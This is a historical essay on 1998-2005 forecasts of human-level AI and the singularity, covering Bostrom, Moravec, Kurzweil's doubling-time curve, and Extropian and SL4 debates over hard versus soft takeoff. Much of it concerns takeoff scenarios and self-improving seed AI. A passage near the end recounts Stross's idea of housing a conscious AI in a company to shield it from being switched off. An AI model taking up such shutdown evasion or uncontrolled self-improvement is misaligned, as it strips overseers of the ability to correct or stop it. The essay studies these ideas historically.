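Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, although every date in the second row of the table is later than that. He noted that the trend had survived several changes of technology, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, but that it had also depended on rising spending. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and progress might slow once funding levelled off. Moravec was more confident in the trend. He recalled that experienced engineers had announced the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres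 across. The industry then solved the problems they listed, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years.

### The time for software

A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to act intelligently. Bostrom proposed creating that program by copying the brain's methods. Researchers would discover the brain's learning rules and the rough structure it starts out with, reproduce both on a computer, and teach the result much as people teach a child. He did not expect people to build the program from hand-entered facts, as in Lenat's Cyc project.

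Imitating the brain would be hopeless if every mental ability depended on its own complicated circuit, evolved over millions of years. Bostrom gave evidence that the cortex, the part of the brain that does most high-level thinking, is more flexible than that. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also has much the same structure throughout, even in different species. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

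He then offered "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", or 2012. He based this mainly on how much had happened in the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982. The evidence from ferrets and Braille readers is good reason to think that little knowledge is missing, but finding it could still take a very long time.

Bostrom assumed that hardware and software would develop in parallel, so whichever is ready later sets the date. With his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware is ready by 2008 but the software not until 2012. With the upper estimate, the hardware comes later than the software, in 2015 or 2024. If AI laboratories need another decade to get such a computer, the latest date is 2034, just after the "first third of the next century", the period in which he argued that superhuman AI would arrive. He expected superintelligence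 to follow human-level AI soon, because faster hardware alone would double an AI's speed every eighteen months, and one AI might be able to copy another's skills without repeating the training.

If his guess about software had been sixty years instead of fifteen, the human-level machine would arrive in 2057 for every entry in the table, whatever the brain's computing power. The careful part of the calculation therefore affects the date only if the software guess is short.

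Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware because AI programs had improved once researchers had more computing power. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely enough to match an insect. Research groups had multiplied and funding had shrunk, so researchers had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to ones costing thousands. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. At 100 MIPS, such programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and robot vehicles could follow roads.

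This is a good explanation of why AI had disappointed people, and Bostrom relied on it too. It shows that the field had needed more computing power, but not that it needed nothing else. Moravec's examples are mostly tasks such as vision and speech recognition, where researchers already had some idea what to compute. Even in chess, he credits a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error over forty years, as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions programs could search.

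Moravec also expected a delay between the arrival of the hardware and the arrival of a machine with the full range of human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape and computer performance as a slowly rising flood. The flood had covered arithmetic, in the lowlands, decades earlier and had now reached chess and theorem proving in the foothills. Physical skill and social interaction were still dry on the mountain peaks. He thought that at the present rate the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048, some twenty years after a home computer could match a brain.

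### What Bostrom revised

By 2000, Bostrom had become more definite about hardware, though less so about software. He started from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM expected to finish around 2005 and that would perform over 10¹⁵ operations per second. If computer speed doubled every two years, a rate he called "conservative", the fastest computer would reach his upper estimate of the brain's processing power before 2019.

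For software, instead of the fifteen years, he described two ways people might succeed. They could learn the brain's principles and copy them, or use nanotechnology to scan a frozen brain in detail and then simulate it. He admitted that it was hard to analyse rigorously how long this would take, and concluded only that the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years merited serious attention. He was also cautious about takeoff. Hardware growth alone could make machines think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching the human level. But improvements to the machines' design might get harder to find, and he saw no clear way to predict whether they would.

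Bostrom also added four postscripts to the earlier paper. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a computer capable of 10¹³ operations per second for 2000, which put progress on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected. He also changed what he was extrapolating, because supercomputers were now gaining speed mainly by using more processors. He thought forecasters should track how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy.

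By October 2005 the fastest computer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, performed 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 2000 Bostrom had expected Blue Gene to be about four times as fast, but this was still well above Moravec's estimate for the brain. The top speed had doubled every 12.7 months on average since December 1997, close to the fastest rate in the table. The hardware had arrived on time, but Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

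Estimates of the brain's computing power had meanwhile spread further apart. A new project, Blue Brain, planned to simulate a small column of cortex in great detail, and simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The highest estimate was now 200,000 times the lowest, a difference equal to between 18 and 35 years of hardware progress. Bostrom treated the new figure as an upper bound and mentioned that an estimate based on hearing agreed with Moravec's.

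The last postscript, from March 2008, is the first to give a probability. Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%. He explained that he had deliberately written "the case for", and that one could also make a case against. The paper's wording supports this explanation, but anyone who had quoted the paper as a forecast had overstated his confidence.

### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

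Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded reading-machine and speech-recognition companies, thought forecasters like these were too conservative. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was now doubling every year. He called Moore's law the fifth in a series of technologies, each of which slows as it approaches its limits until another takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

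Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain the pattern. An evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the results of one stage to produce the next, so it speeds up. As it becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which speed it up further.

Kurzweil gave a simple model of this for computers. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build them. The power of a computer at a given price is proportional to *W*, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. If the world always spends the same amount on computing, *W*′ is proportional to *W*, and growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time. That is the case *d* = 2 from the 1998 debate. But if spending also grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking. He called the result double exponential growth. The formula he printed as the solution contains a slip in the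 algebra, but his equations do lead to double exponential growth, and so does the curve that he fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

On this curve, the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. Unlike Yudkowsky's arithmetic from 1998, the curve never reaches infinity. The forecast requires spending on computers to keep growing exponentially throughout, but it does not require machines to take over the research.

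Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, between Bostrom's two estimates. He multiplied that by ten billion for the human race. The last column of the table shows how his dates change if the doubling time stays at the value his curve gives for 2000.

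| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | With a fixed doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2028 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2048 |
| The whole human race for $1,000 | 2049 | 2068 |
| The whole human race for one cent | 2059 | 2088 |

The shrinking doubling time moves the first date by only five years but the last by nearly thirty. The first date depends more on the length chosen for a fixed doubling time. With Bostrom's conservative choice of two years, $1,000 would not buy a brain's worth of computing until about 2046.

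Elsewhere in the essay, Kurzweil predicts that supercomputers will match a human brain by 2010 and personal computers around 2020. The second date is too early even by his own curve, which gives a $1,000 computer only about 6% of a brain's computing power in 2020. He was hardly worried about errors in his estimate for the brain, because if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, the date would slip by about nine years, and if it were a billion times more complex, by about 24.

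Kurzweil's argument was weaker when he extended the law from computers to progress in general. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes from counting the first decade as 20 years, the second as 40 and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, which adds up to 20,460. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* took "progress" to mean something like the growth of knowledge, understanding or well-being, and judged the claim wildly wrong.

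Progress has no unit of measurement comparable to calculations per second. In February 2002 Yudkowsky, who agreed with Kurzweil about much else, complained on the Extropians list that he could not remember any medical discovery since he was about thirteen as dramatic as the smallpox vaccine. He joked that hype about exponential doubling was growing so fast that by 2008 people would be predicting a singularity in 1840. Sandberg answered that the first discovery in a field looks enormous because people compare it with having nothing. He added that a second vaccine might be better than the first, but the improvement would show up mostly in statistics.

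Kurzweil accepted that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design, and he treated progress in scanning as another exponential trend. He predicted that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection. As evidence that people could turn such data into working programs, he described Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds.

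He also had one series of figures for software. A speech recognition program cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words in 1985, while one in 2000 cost $50 and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words. These figures measure how well a program transcribes speech, which it can do perfectly without understanding what was said.

Kurzweil did commit to a date for the software. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for his bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and Kapor bet against it. That date is six years after Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, so he allowed much less time for the software than Moravec did.

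### Dates without a calculation

The Extropians knew Kurzweil's essay well. J. R. Molloy had posted the text to their list in February 2001 in case it disappeared from the web. But the earliest dates on the list were not based on Kurzweil's curve or anyone else's.

On 15 October 2001, Yudkowsky described his forecast for the singularity as a probability curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. The next day he put a 90% probability on 2005 to 2020, or on 2005 to 2025 if nobody organised an effort to bring it about. He called a forecast of 2050 "absurd", barring nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology. In January 2002 somebody reminded him that he had said 2008 to 2025 a year earlier and asked whether anything had changed. He replied that his forecast was now 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

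These figures are fairly consistent with one another, but no calculation accompanies them. Putting 90% of the probability for an unsolved research problem into fifteen years takes a lot of confidence, when the hardware dates alone ran from 2004 to 2024. A peak at 2008–2010 requires either that the brain's computing power is near the bottom of Bostrom's range or that an AI needs much less computing power than a brain. It also requires the programmers to succeed almost as soon as they have the computer.

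Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, like his five-year estimate from 1998, depends on effort. The latest date in its range shifts by five years depending on whether people organise. He specified that his curve was for a world with a Singularity Institute, so he was partly forecasting the success of his own organisation.

Two other members in the same thread disagreed widely: Dan Clemmensen, who was working on a router for the core of the internet, was "still on track for 2006", while Spike Jones expected about fifty more years before a hard takeoff. Clemmensen placed most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, and had the impression that newer ones were moving towards 2015–2020. He knew his own date was extreme. He and his wife were still saving for retirement in about 2015 and for their daughter's college education from 2008, because he might be wrong. If he was right, the money would be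 meaningless anyway. The following day he told another member that she had "at most 20 years" to influence events, which would put his outer limit around 2021.

Steve Nichols thought the whole debate was like predictions that the world would end at the millennium, except that believers could keep moving the date. Clemmensen replied that those predictions depended on faith, whereas forecasts of the singularity were consistent with trend lines. This is a good defence of Moravec's date for cheap hardware, but a much weaker one of Clemmensen's own date, because a trend line could put a supercomputer as powerful as a brain in 2006 but there was none for the program it would have to run.

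### Age, embarrassment and credibility

Another member of the list wondered whether the dates people predicted depended on their age, with the young expecting faster change than those who had been adults for decades. Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected the singularity sooner than Yudkowsky, who was 22. Yudkowsky thought this settled the matter ("So much for that"). Clemmensen's case shows that age doesn't determine a person's forecast, but younger people might still tend to expect faster change.

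Eugene Leitl suggested a different motive for choosing 2040 or 2050, which was that forecasters could avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or the "dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies keep the frozen dead. Yudkowsky took this seriously. He didn't want to look foolish either, since it might lose him support for his causes, but he thought that people who couldn't bear the risk ended up planning for 2040 when nearly all the probability came earlier. Leitl was joking partly about himself. A year earlier, he had put the most likely date slightly after 2020 and written that he would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050, adding that anyone who wanted to tell him he was wrong could leave a note by the dewar.

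Forecasters might choose a distant date to avoid embarrassment, or an early one to make their project look urgent. Neither motive shows whether a particular date is right.

Andrew Lias thought it better to give no dates. AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident forecasts, he wrote in October 2000, and many outsiders now treated the field as a joke. The singularity might come in 2020, in 2520 or the next day (Lias). Leitl objected that one could surely assign probabilities to these dates. Lias largely agreed, and said he too would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050. But he added that the brain might be five or six orders of magnitude more complex than people thought, a possibility he credited to Vinge. With computers doubling in speed every eighteen months, that would delay the hardware by 25 to 30 years, and it might make the software too complicated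 for anyone to write.

He worried mainly that if the people who had thought hardest about the singularity tied their warnings to a year, and the year passed without one, nobody would listen to them when it mattered. He had private guesses but declined to "publicly stake [his] reputation on them". If other cautious members did the same, the forecasts posted to the list were more confident than its members were as a whole.

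## Would the world see large advances first? The argument of 2000 to 2005

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected superintelligence within a few decades, but they disagreed about what people would see before then. Kurzweil thought that someone living in 2015 would be surrounded by obvious progress, while Yudkowsky thought the same person might see nothing unusual until a few weeks or less before superintelligence arrived.

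### Kurzweil's steady climb

On 11 June 2002, Kurzweil and Vinge answered questions in an online chat co-produced by two science-fiction magazines. According to the transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil expected "strong AI", a machine capable of passing the Turing test, by 2029. He thought such a machine would soon surpass people because computers would keep getting faster and machines can share knowledge by copying it, which brains can't do. But he added that this was not yet the singularity. He expected that by around the mid-2040s, strong AI combined with nanotechnology and other trends would make technology appear to "tear the fabric of human understanding".

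Someone in the audience asked whether people would notice the singularity when it happened. Kurzweil answered that life would seem more and more exciting, and that people could already feel the acceleration. He counted hundreds of programs that did one narrow task well, and expected them to become less narrow over time. He expected the change to come from thousands of smaller advances in circuits, brain research, software and communications, rather than from one project.

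In this picture, no single advance matters enough to take the world by surprise, but software has to keep up with hardware. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a written exchange from the same year, discusses whether software also improves exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. Twenty-five years earlier, he said, a dozen or more people had needed at least a year to do what his teams of three or four now did in a few months. If productivity doubled every six years, programmers would be about 23 times as productive in 2029 as in 2002, but this large gain would help little if they didn't know what to write.

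Kurzweil proposed copying the brain. He said that researchers already had detailed models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and he expected them to have models of all several hundred within about 25 years. Outsiders could track progress toward his forecast by counting the regions modeled.

### A seed AI in a laboratory

Yudkowsky's forecast was about one program, a seed AI, which starts below the human level and is built to improve its own design. Most of its progress happens inside the project building it, so it need not affect the computer industry or the economy until it is nearly finished.

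Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI* ("general intelligence and seed AI"), listed what the Singularity Institute's programmers would have to achieve. After getting the parts to work separately, they would make them produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance, but general machinery would have to produce it without specially written code.

After that, the AI would need concepts. The programmers might write one for "three billiard balls" by hand, then work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and to "number". Later they would delete the concept of three and put the AI in a simulated world where it was useful, to see whether the AI would form it again. Yudkowsky expected forming the concept of number unaided to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe along the way.

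These are milestones for programmers, and most would not have impressed an outsider. Ordinary programs had been playing tic-tac-toe since the 1950s, and nothing on the list could be sold as a product.

Next, the AI would use its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own code. People would then teach it until its skills, especially in design, approached human levels. Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as the point when the AI is improving itself without significant human help and won't stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. He thought this would probably begin when the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but was still well short of human ability. For safety planning, he wanted programmers to assume it could begin much earlier.

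This definition describes how the AI improves but gives no duration, whereas the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives "days or hours". Yudkowsky gave a duration later that month, in a reply to Charles Hixson, a member of the Extropians list who had taken the argument about shrinking doubling times literally. Hixson started in March 2001 with a doubling time of 18 months, halved it each time, and found that computer speed would become infinite in March 2004. His sum is correct, since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. Yudkowsky replied that the arithmetic was a metaphor and could apply only once human-equivalent AIs were doing the research. Until then, he said, computers would keep doubling in speed every 18 months. After that, better software and extra hardware would probably make the AI superintelligent in a couple of weeks.

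He also thought that any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start developing an AI, if it knew how, and that this had probably been true since 1995. If so, hardware trends give almost no warning, because all that is missing is an idea that somebody could have at any time.

Yudkowsky was scornful of the idea of a slow singularity. In May 2001, he told the Extropians that a "significant faction" thought it silly, and that he expected the last hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club" on the same day as he did. Samantha Atkins objected that the fast path assumed a lot of magic. Yudkowsky answered that on the fast path an AI quickly becomes superintelligent after reaching some threshold, whereas on the slow path a human-equivalent AI stays near that level for fifty years.

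But hardly anyone defended that slow path. Kurzweil expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and even More, the most cautious of them, expected progress to accelerate. An AI that doubled its abilities every two years would be about a thousand times more capable after twenty. People would have two decades to watch that growth, even though it would be nothing like a fifty-year standstill.

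Yudkowsky's technical writing was more careful. In a draft he quoted on SL4 in February 2002, he distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Human culture is an example of the weak kind, because new knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but doesn't change the brain. Strong self-improvement happens when a mind redesigns itself, so that the mind doing the improving also gets better. He concluded that nobody could safely assume strong self-improvement would be at least exponential early on or at most exponential later. This is equally consistent with a long quiet period followed by either a sudden rise or no rise at all.

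### The post of 15 June 2002

Yudkowsky, in the audience for the 11 June chat, asked Kurzweil to reconcile superintelligent AI in 2029 with a singularity that would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. Kurzweil said that passing the Turing test would not immediately cause such a tear. It would take "a bit longer" for computers to continue their growth, for people to create many more such machines, for the machines to evolve into "true super intelligences", and for all this to combine with nanotechnology and mature.

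Four days later, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 list that this was one of two "really bizarre" things he had heard Kurzweil say. He heard the other at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asked why AIs thinking a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up the development of technology. He recalled Kurzweil replying that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to "remain on course".

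Yudkowsky argued from these remarks that Kurzweil expected industry to produce superhuman AI, brain implants and uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) and then continue as before. On this reading, superintelligence changes technological progress no more than earlier inventions did. As evidence, Yudkowsky cited Kurzweil's timeline, which goes "unblinkingly" from one human brain's worth of computing for $1,000 to a thousand brains' worth about a decade later. He concluded that what Kurzweil called the singularity was ordinary progress.

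The transcript supports only part of Yudkowsky's account. The words about 2040 that he quoted as Kurzweil's come from Yudkowsky's own question. Kurzweil had said "by around the mid 2040s", which makes the gap after 2029 longer than Yudkowsky reported, but this was when Kurzweil expected the rupture to be clear, not when he expected it to begin. Yudkowsky was more accurate when he wrote that Kurzweil expected superhuman AI in 2029. Kurzweil had talked of machines passing human intelligence by then, but his answer placed true superintelligence later.

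Yudkowsky also wrongly claimed in the post that Kurzweil would never admit that understanding intelligence might produce AI sooner than copying the brain. In the exchange with More, Kurzweil wrote that he did not consider copying the brain the only way to strong AI. He used it because it proved at least one workable path existed.

Yudkowsky was mostly right on the central point, that superintelligence leaves the pace of progress unaffected in Kurzweil's forecast. The doubling time on Kurzweil's published curve is 11.5 months in 2019, 10.1 months in 2029 and 9.0 months in 2039. So progress does speed up after 2029, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that the gears keep turning "at exactly the same pace". But the doubling time falls by 11.5% in every decade on the curve, including the decades just before and after strong AI arrives in 2029, so a reader could not identify that date from the curve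 alone.

This is because Kurzweil's model ties the growth of knowledge to the computing power in use, and gives a calculation the same weight whether it is part of a company's payroll or an artificial engineer's thinking. Yudkowsky was in effect objecting to this assumption. If payroll software contributes little to research and an artificial engineer contributes a lot, research should speed up sharply when people start running artificial engineers.

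Kurzweil's own prices make the objection stronger. On his curve, $1,000 buys about 62 brains' worth of computing in 2029, so a million brains' worth costs about $16 million. If a program could use all that power to think faster, a company could own a mind that did a year of thinking in 32 seconds. By 2045 it could do 16 million years of thinking. Many processors do not necessarily make one mind faster, and experiments would still take time. But Kurzweil needed to explain why such a machine would only keep industry on its old curve, and he did not do so in the chat.

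He could have argued that keeping Moore's law going would take far more research as chips approached their physical limits. For growth to stay on the old curve, the difficulty factor would have to be about 2 once machines took over the research. This is possible, but if doublings had been getting harder much more slowly until then, it would be quite a coincidence for the factor to jump just as the machines took over.

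Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap in April 2002, when Kurzweil debated Gregory Stock, who wrote *Metaman*. Stock thought people would remain biological because uploading was too difficult. Yudkowsky and others in the audience pointed out that what was hard for humans might be feasible for the machine intelligences that Stock expected. Kurzweil did not use this argument, although it would have helped him.

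Still, Kurzweil could reasonably separate the arrival of a superhuman mind from the transformation of the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise of Kurzweil had prompted Yudkowsky's post, had made this distinction a year earlier. In *FW: Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald*, Goertzel (2001) rejected Yudkowsky's view that the singularity happens as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence exists. He argued that such an intelligence could appear without far-reaching effects on humanity, as one does in a story by Stanislaw Lem.

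The disagreement was therefore partly about what "singularity" meant. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book defined it as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. That definition centers on the pace of change and does not mention superintelligence. But in *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) still expected machines to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then to "soar past it". Even with a shared definition, the disagreement about what would happen between 2029 and 2045 would have remained.

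### Slow companies and fast ones

Max More had argued in 1998 that companies and institutions would hold back even a superintelligence. In the 2002 exchange he told Kurzweil that parts of technology and society advance at different speeds, "with the slower holding back the faster". He had worked with organisations whose culture and business processes resisted change, and he expected psychological and cultural factors to reduce the shock.

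Kurzweil agreed about the different speeds but did not think the slower parts held back the faster ones. Some people still ploughed with oxen, he wrote, and this had not slowed the design of microprocessors at Intel. He compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. In the dispute over stem cells, for example, he said opposition to therapeutic cloning had pushed researchers towards turning one type of cell directly into another, which he thought would be the better method anyway.

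A slow sector holds back a fast one only if the fast one needs it. Intel doesn't need the ploughman, but it does need factories, electricity and customers. Software is a more serious example, because Kurzweil's own figures had it improving at a sixth of the rate of hardware. If AI needs both, and studying the brain offers no shortcut, software will limit the rate of progress however fast chips improve.

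On More's view, people would also have longer to see what is coming. If a company takes ten years to reorganise around a new machine, the public can see the disputes and job losses during that time. But the reorganisation starts only after somebody has decided to use the machine, so it gives no warning of an AI that is still improving in a laboratory.

Neither More nor Kurzweil thought they disagreed much. More wrote that the difference between their dates would seem large only once the event was close, and he expected their views to keep converging. But he insisted that even temporary, local setbacks could be deadly for many people, and Kurzweil strongly agreed.

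### Goertzel's intermediate stages

Goertzel was developing his own AI system, Novamente, and he doubted that self-improvement was a single ability that a machine either had or lacked. In February 2002 he described three grades of it on SL4:

- a human brain learns new ways of thinking and learning, but its low-level mechanisms stay the same;
- an "uber-brain" could also insert new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals;
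- a more radical brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else.

An AI might spend years at one stage before reaching the next. Observers could then watch for the intermediate stages, if they could tell which stage a machine had reached.

Christian Szegedy, another member of the list, doubted that anyone could. Almost any reasonably complex computing system can in principle compute whatever another can, so the grades could differ only in efficiency. To measure the difference, Goertzel would have to choose a set of tasks, describe them exactly, and show that one kind of system must take longer on them than another. Proving that a task cannot be done faster is extremely hard even for simple systems. Goertzel had said that he might produce a mathematical version "next month". *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) followed in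 March, but it gave what he called "rough informal definitions". He explained that a mathematical version would involve arbitrary decisions, and he was not sure how much it would add.

Szegedy's objection is a good one against a formal theory, but people who want a warning need only examples of tasks that machines have recently started doing, not a proof that no lower-grade machine could do them. Goertzel gave some examples in June 2002, in a thread called "How hard a Singularity?".

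He thought an AI would understand human language and knowledge well before it could drastically improve its own source code. It would learn mathematics much as students do, by reading proofs and picking up strategies that textbooks rarely state. It would learn programming by reading other people's code and working with experienced programmers. Improving its own code that much would come later because it takes long chains of difficult inference, whereas most conversation needs broad knowledge but only fairly simple thinking.

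Yudkowsky found this order "extremely odd". An AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, but is far removed from human language. He argued that it can run thousands of experiments on code without knowing anything about the outside world, and can solve coding problems with its own concepts rather than human ones.

Each of them had identified a real difficulty. Code gives quick and clear feedback, so an AI could easily practise on it. But making a program run faster is a different skill from making a mind more intelligent, and fast feedback on the first skill gives the AI no feedback on the second. Goertzel was referring to the second skill when he called self-modification hard.

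Goertzel and Yudkowsky's disagreement was also about how much warning people would get. Goertzel expected that people would be able to talk to AIs, and have them prove theorems and write programs, before any AI could redesign itself. If Yudkowsky was right, the first AI to take off might be unable to hold a conversation until the takeoff was under way. Goertzel accepted that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if somebody built a seed AI in Yudkowsky's way first, but he thought this approach was very unlikely to work in the foreseeable future.

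### Opponents, lawyers and shell companies

Spike Jones asked on the Extropians list on 27 December 2001 whether somebody might slow the transition down on purpose, after a remark by Yudkowsky about people "in denial" of the hard takeoff. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, suggested that the equation for the growth of knowledge might have a term that nobody had noticed because it had been zero at the rates of growth seen so far. He imagined a misguided, though not necessarily hostile, AI that tried to stop other AIs from developing the next generation. Some humans already wanted to reverse the advance of knowledge, and an AI with the same aim might be far better at it. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the Spike, another name for the singularity.

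J. R. Molloy replied the same day in *Who Owns The Singularity?* (Molloy, 2001). He considered human opponents the likelier problem, since everyone knew they existed. The computer scientist Bill Joy had already called for people to relinquish dangerous technologies, and opponents might use human-level AI to slow or reverse the transition. Molloy added, perhaps not entirely seriously, that fast-growing litigation in the United States might smother innovation. Yet he concluded that the net effect would be "hard takeoff or no takeoff".

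That doesn't follow. Suppose that opponents always cancel half of the machines' research. Every doubling takes twice as long, so Yudkowsky's four-year illustration takes eight years. It is still an explosion, but people have more time to observe it. To stop it, the opposition would have to become more effective as the machines did, which Jones's hostile AI might achieve. If such opponents reacted only after each advance, progress would come in bursts with pauses between them, which are Jones's Spikelets. The lawsuits Molloy mentioned would also usually delay a technology rather than abolish it.

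The novelist Charlie Stross considered how company law might apply to AI. A limited company can own property, give orders to other companies and follow the instructions in its charter, and in Britain anyone could set one up for about £20. Stross asked whether a company's constitution could require it to carry out instructions that arrived as source code. If so, it would make sense for a company to own a conscious AI and run it on the company's computers, to protect the AI from anyone who might switch it off as just a program. The first human-equivalent AIs could then arrive with the same legal rights as a company.

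This might have helped an AI get around opponents, since a company can defend itself in court. It would also have made the AI part of an existing institution, with a registration, accounts and probably creditors. Law could therefore have been a source of warning, though the members of the thread treated it mainly as an obstacle or a shield.

### Nanotechnology or AI first?

Many people on the lists expected molecular nanotechnology at about the same time as human-level AI. In the June chat, Kurzweil repeated Drexler's question of whether strong AI would come first and be intelligent enough to design nanotechnology, or nanotechnology would come first and let people study the brain in enough detail to build strong AI. Kurzweil found it hard to say which was more plausible, and thought the two might arrive together. Consistent with this, he expected brain-scanning robots by about 2030, a year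 after strong AI.

Yudkowsky usually assumed that AI would come first. In January 2002 he complained that outsiders described the singularity as a confluence of genetics, computing and nanotechnology, whereas the Singularity Institute cared about nanotechnology only as a means to greater-than-human intelligence. He expected a human-equivalent AI to become superintelligent and acquire nanotechnology within the same couple of weeks.

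Nanotechnology gives the world no warning if AI comes first, because it then arrives during the takeoff. But if nanotechnology comes first, people might see desktop factories, new medical treatments and possibly new weapons for years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

But people might then have plenty of warning about nanotechnology and very little about AI. In his reply to Hixson, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the Moon were made of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He thought that with so much computing power, nobody would need to understand intelligence to create it. A programmer could let simple self-copying programs evolve until they became intelligent, which he thought would probably take less than a week. He expected "a sudden, sharp snap" in such a population from stupid individuals to superintelligent ones, without a long period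 in which intelligent beings lived together and developed emotionally.

The same reasoning applies to smaller amounts of hardware. Converting the Moon was not a near-term prospect, and Yudkowsky's figure of a week was a guess about a machine unlike any that existed. But the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to build an AI, and the less time they may spend with half-working AIs that could have taught them something. So the gradual progress Kurzweil expected in nanotechnology and computers might have been followed by the sudden progress Yudkowsky expected in AI.

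### Vinge's two takeoffs

Vinge left both possibilities open. In the chat, he thought second and third generations of superhuman technology might follow within weeks, as in Greg Bear's fiction. He also cited Moravec's remark that people whose intellects were improving along with the technology would see no singularity. Only those who remained at the human level would find the change unknowable. Kurzweil agreed and hoped to be in the first group.

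In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) compared soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might argue afterwards about when it began and ended. He put Kurzweil, Moravec and Stross's novel *Accelerando* in this category. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, perhaps in under 100 hours, and "without obvious precursors". Vinge saw reasons to consider a hard takeoff plausible, or even likely. He imagined it as the side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing success that got out of hand, or the climax of an arms race.

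His definition ties speed to surprise, so it excludes a four-day takeoff that follows thirty years of spectacular AI. Vinge's comparison with avalanches and earthquakes is more helpful. Snow piles up for weeks before an avalanche, and strain builds along a fault for centuries before an earthquake. An expert can identify a dangerous slope but cannot predict the day it will slide. A hard takeoff might likewise have causes that people could see but not use to predict when it would start.

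Vinge still hoped for a soft takeoff. He favoured intelligence amplification partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity. He also thought it might help people keep up with events as the singularity approached. It might not slow the transition, but more people would understand what was happening. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution, so machines designed from scratch might be safer than people made godlike. Vinge agreed that this was a real danger and wanted amplification research to be public and to benefit as many people as possible.

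He also listed symptoms of the no-singularity scenario he had described in 1998. Besides failing software projects, they included demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law and software too poor to support radical research on new hardware. They are among the few signs from these years that a newspaper reader could have checked.

### What counted as an early sign

The other participants did not draw up lists like Vinge's, but their positions imply what should have encouraged or worried them.

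| View | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | More brain regions modelled each year; programs taking over more and more tasks | Computers stay on the curve for decades while AI hardly improves |
| Yudkowsky | A small project's AI starts to improve itself with little help | AIs do most human work for years without becoming superintelligent |
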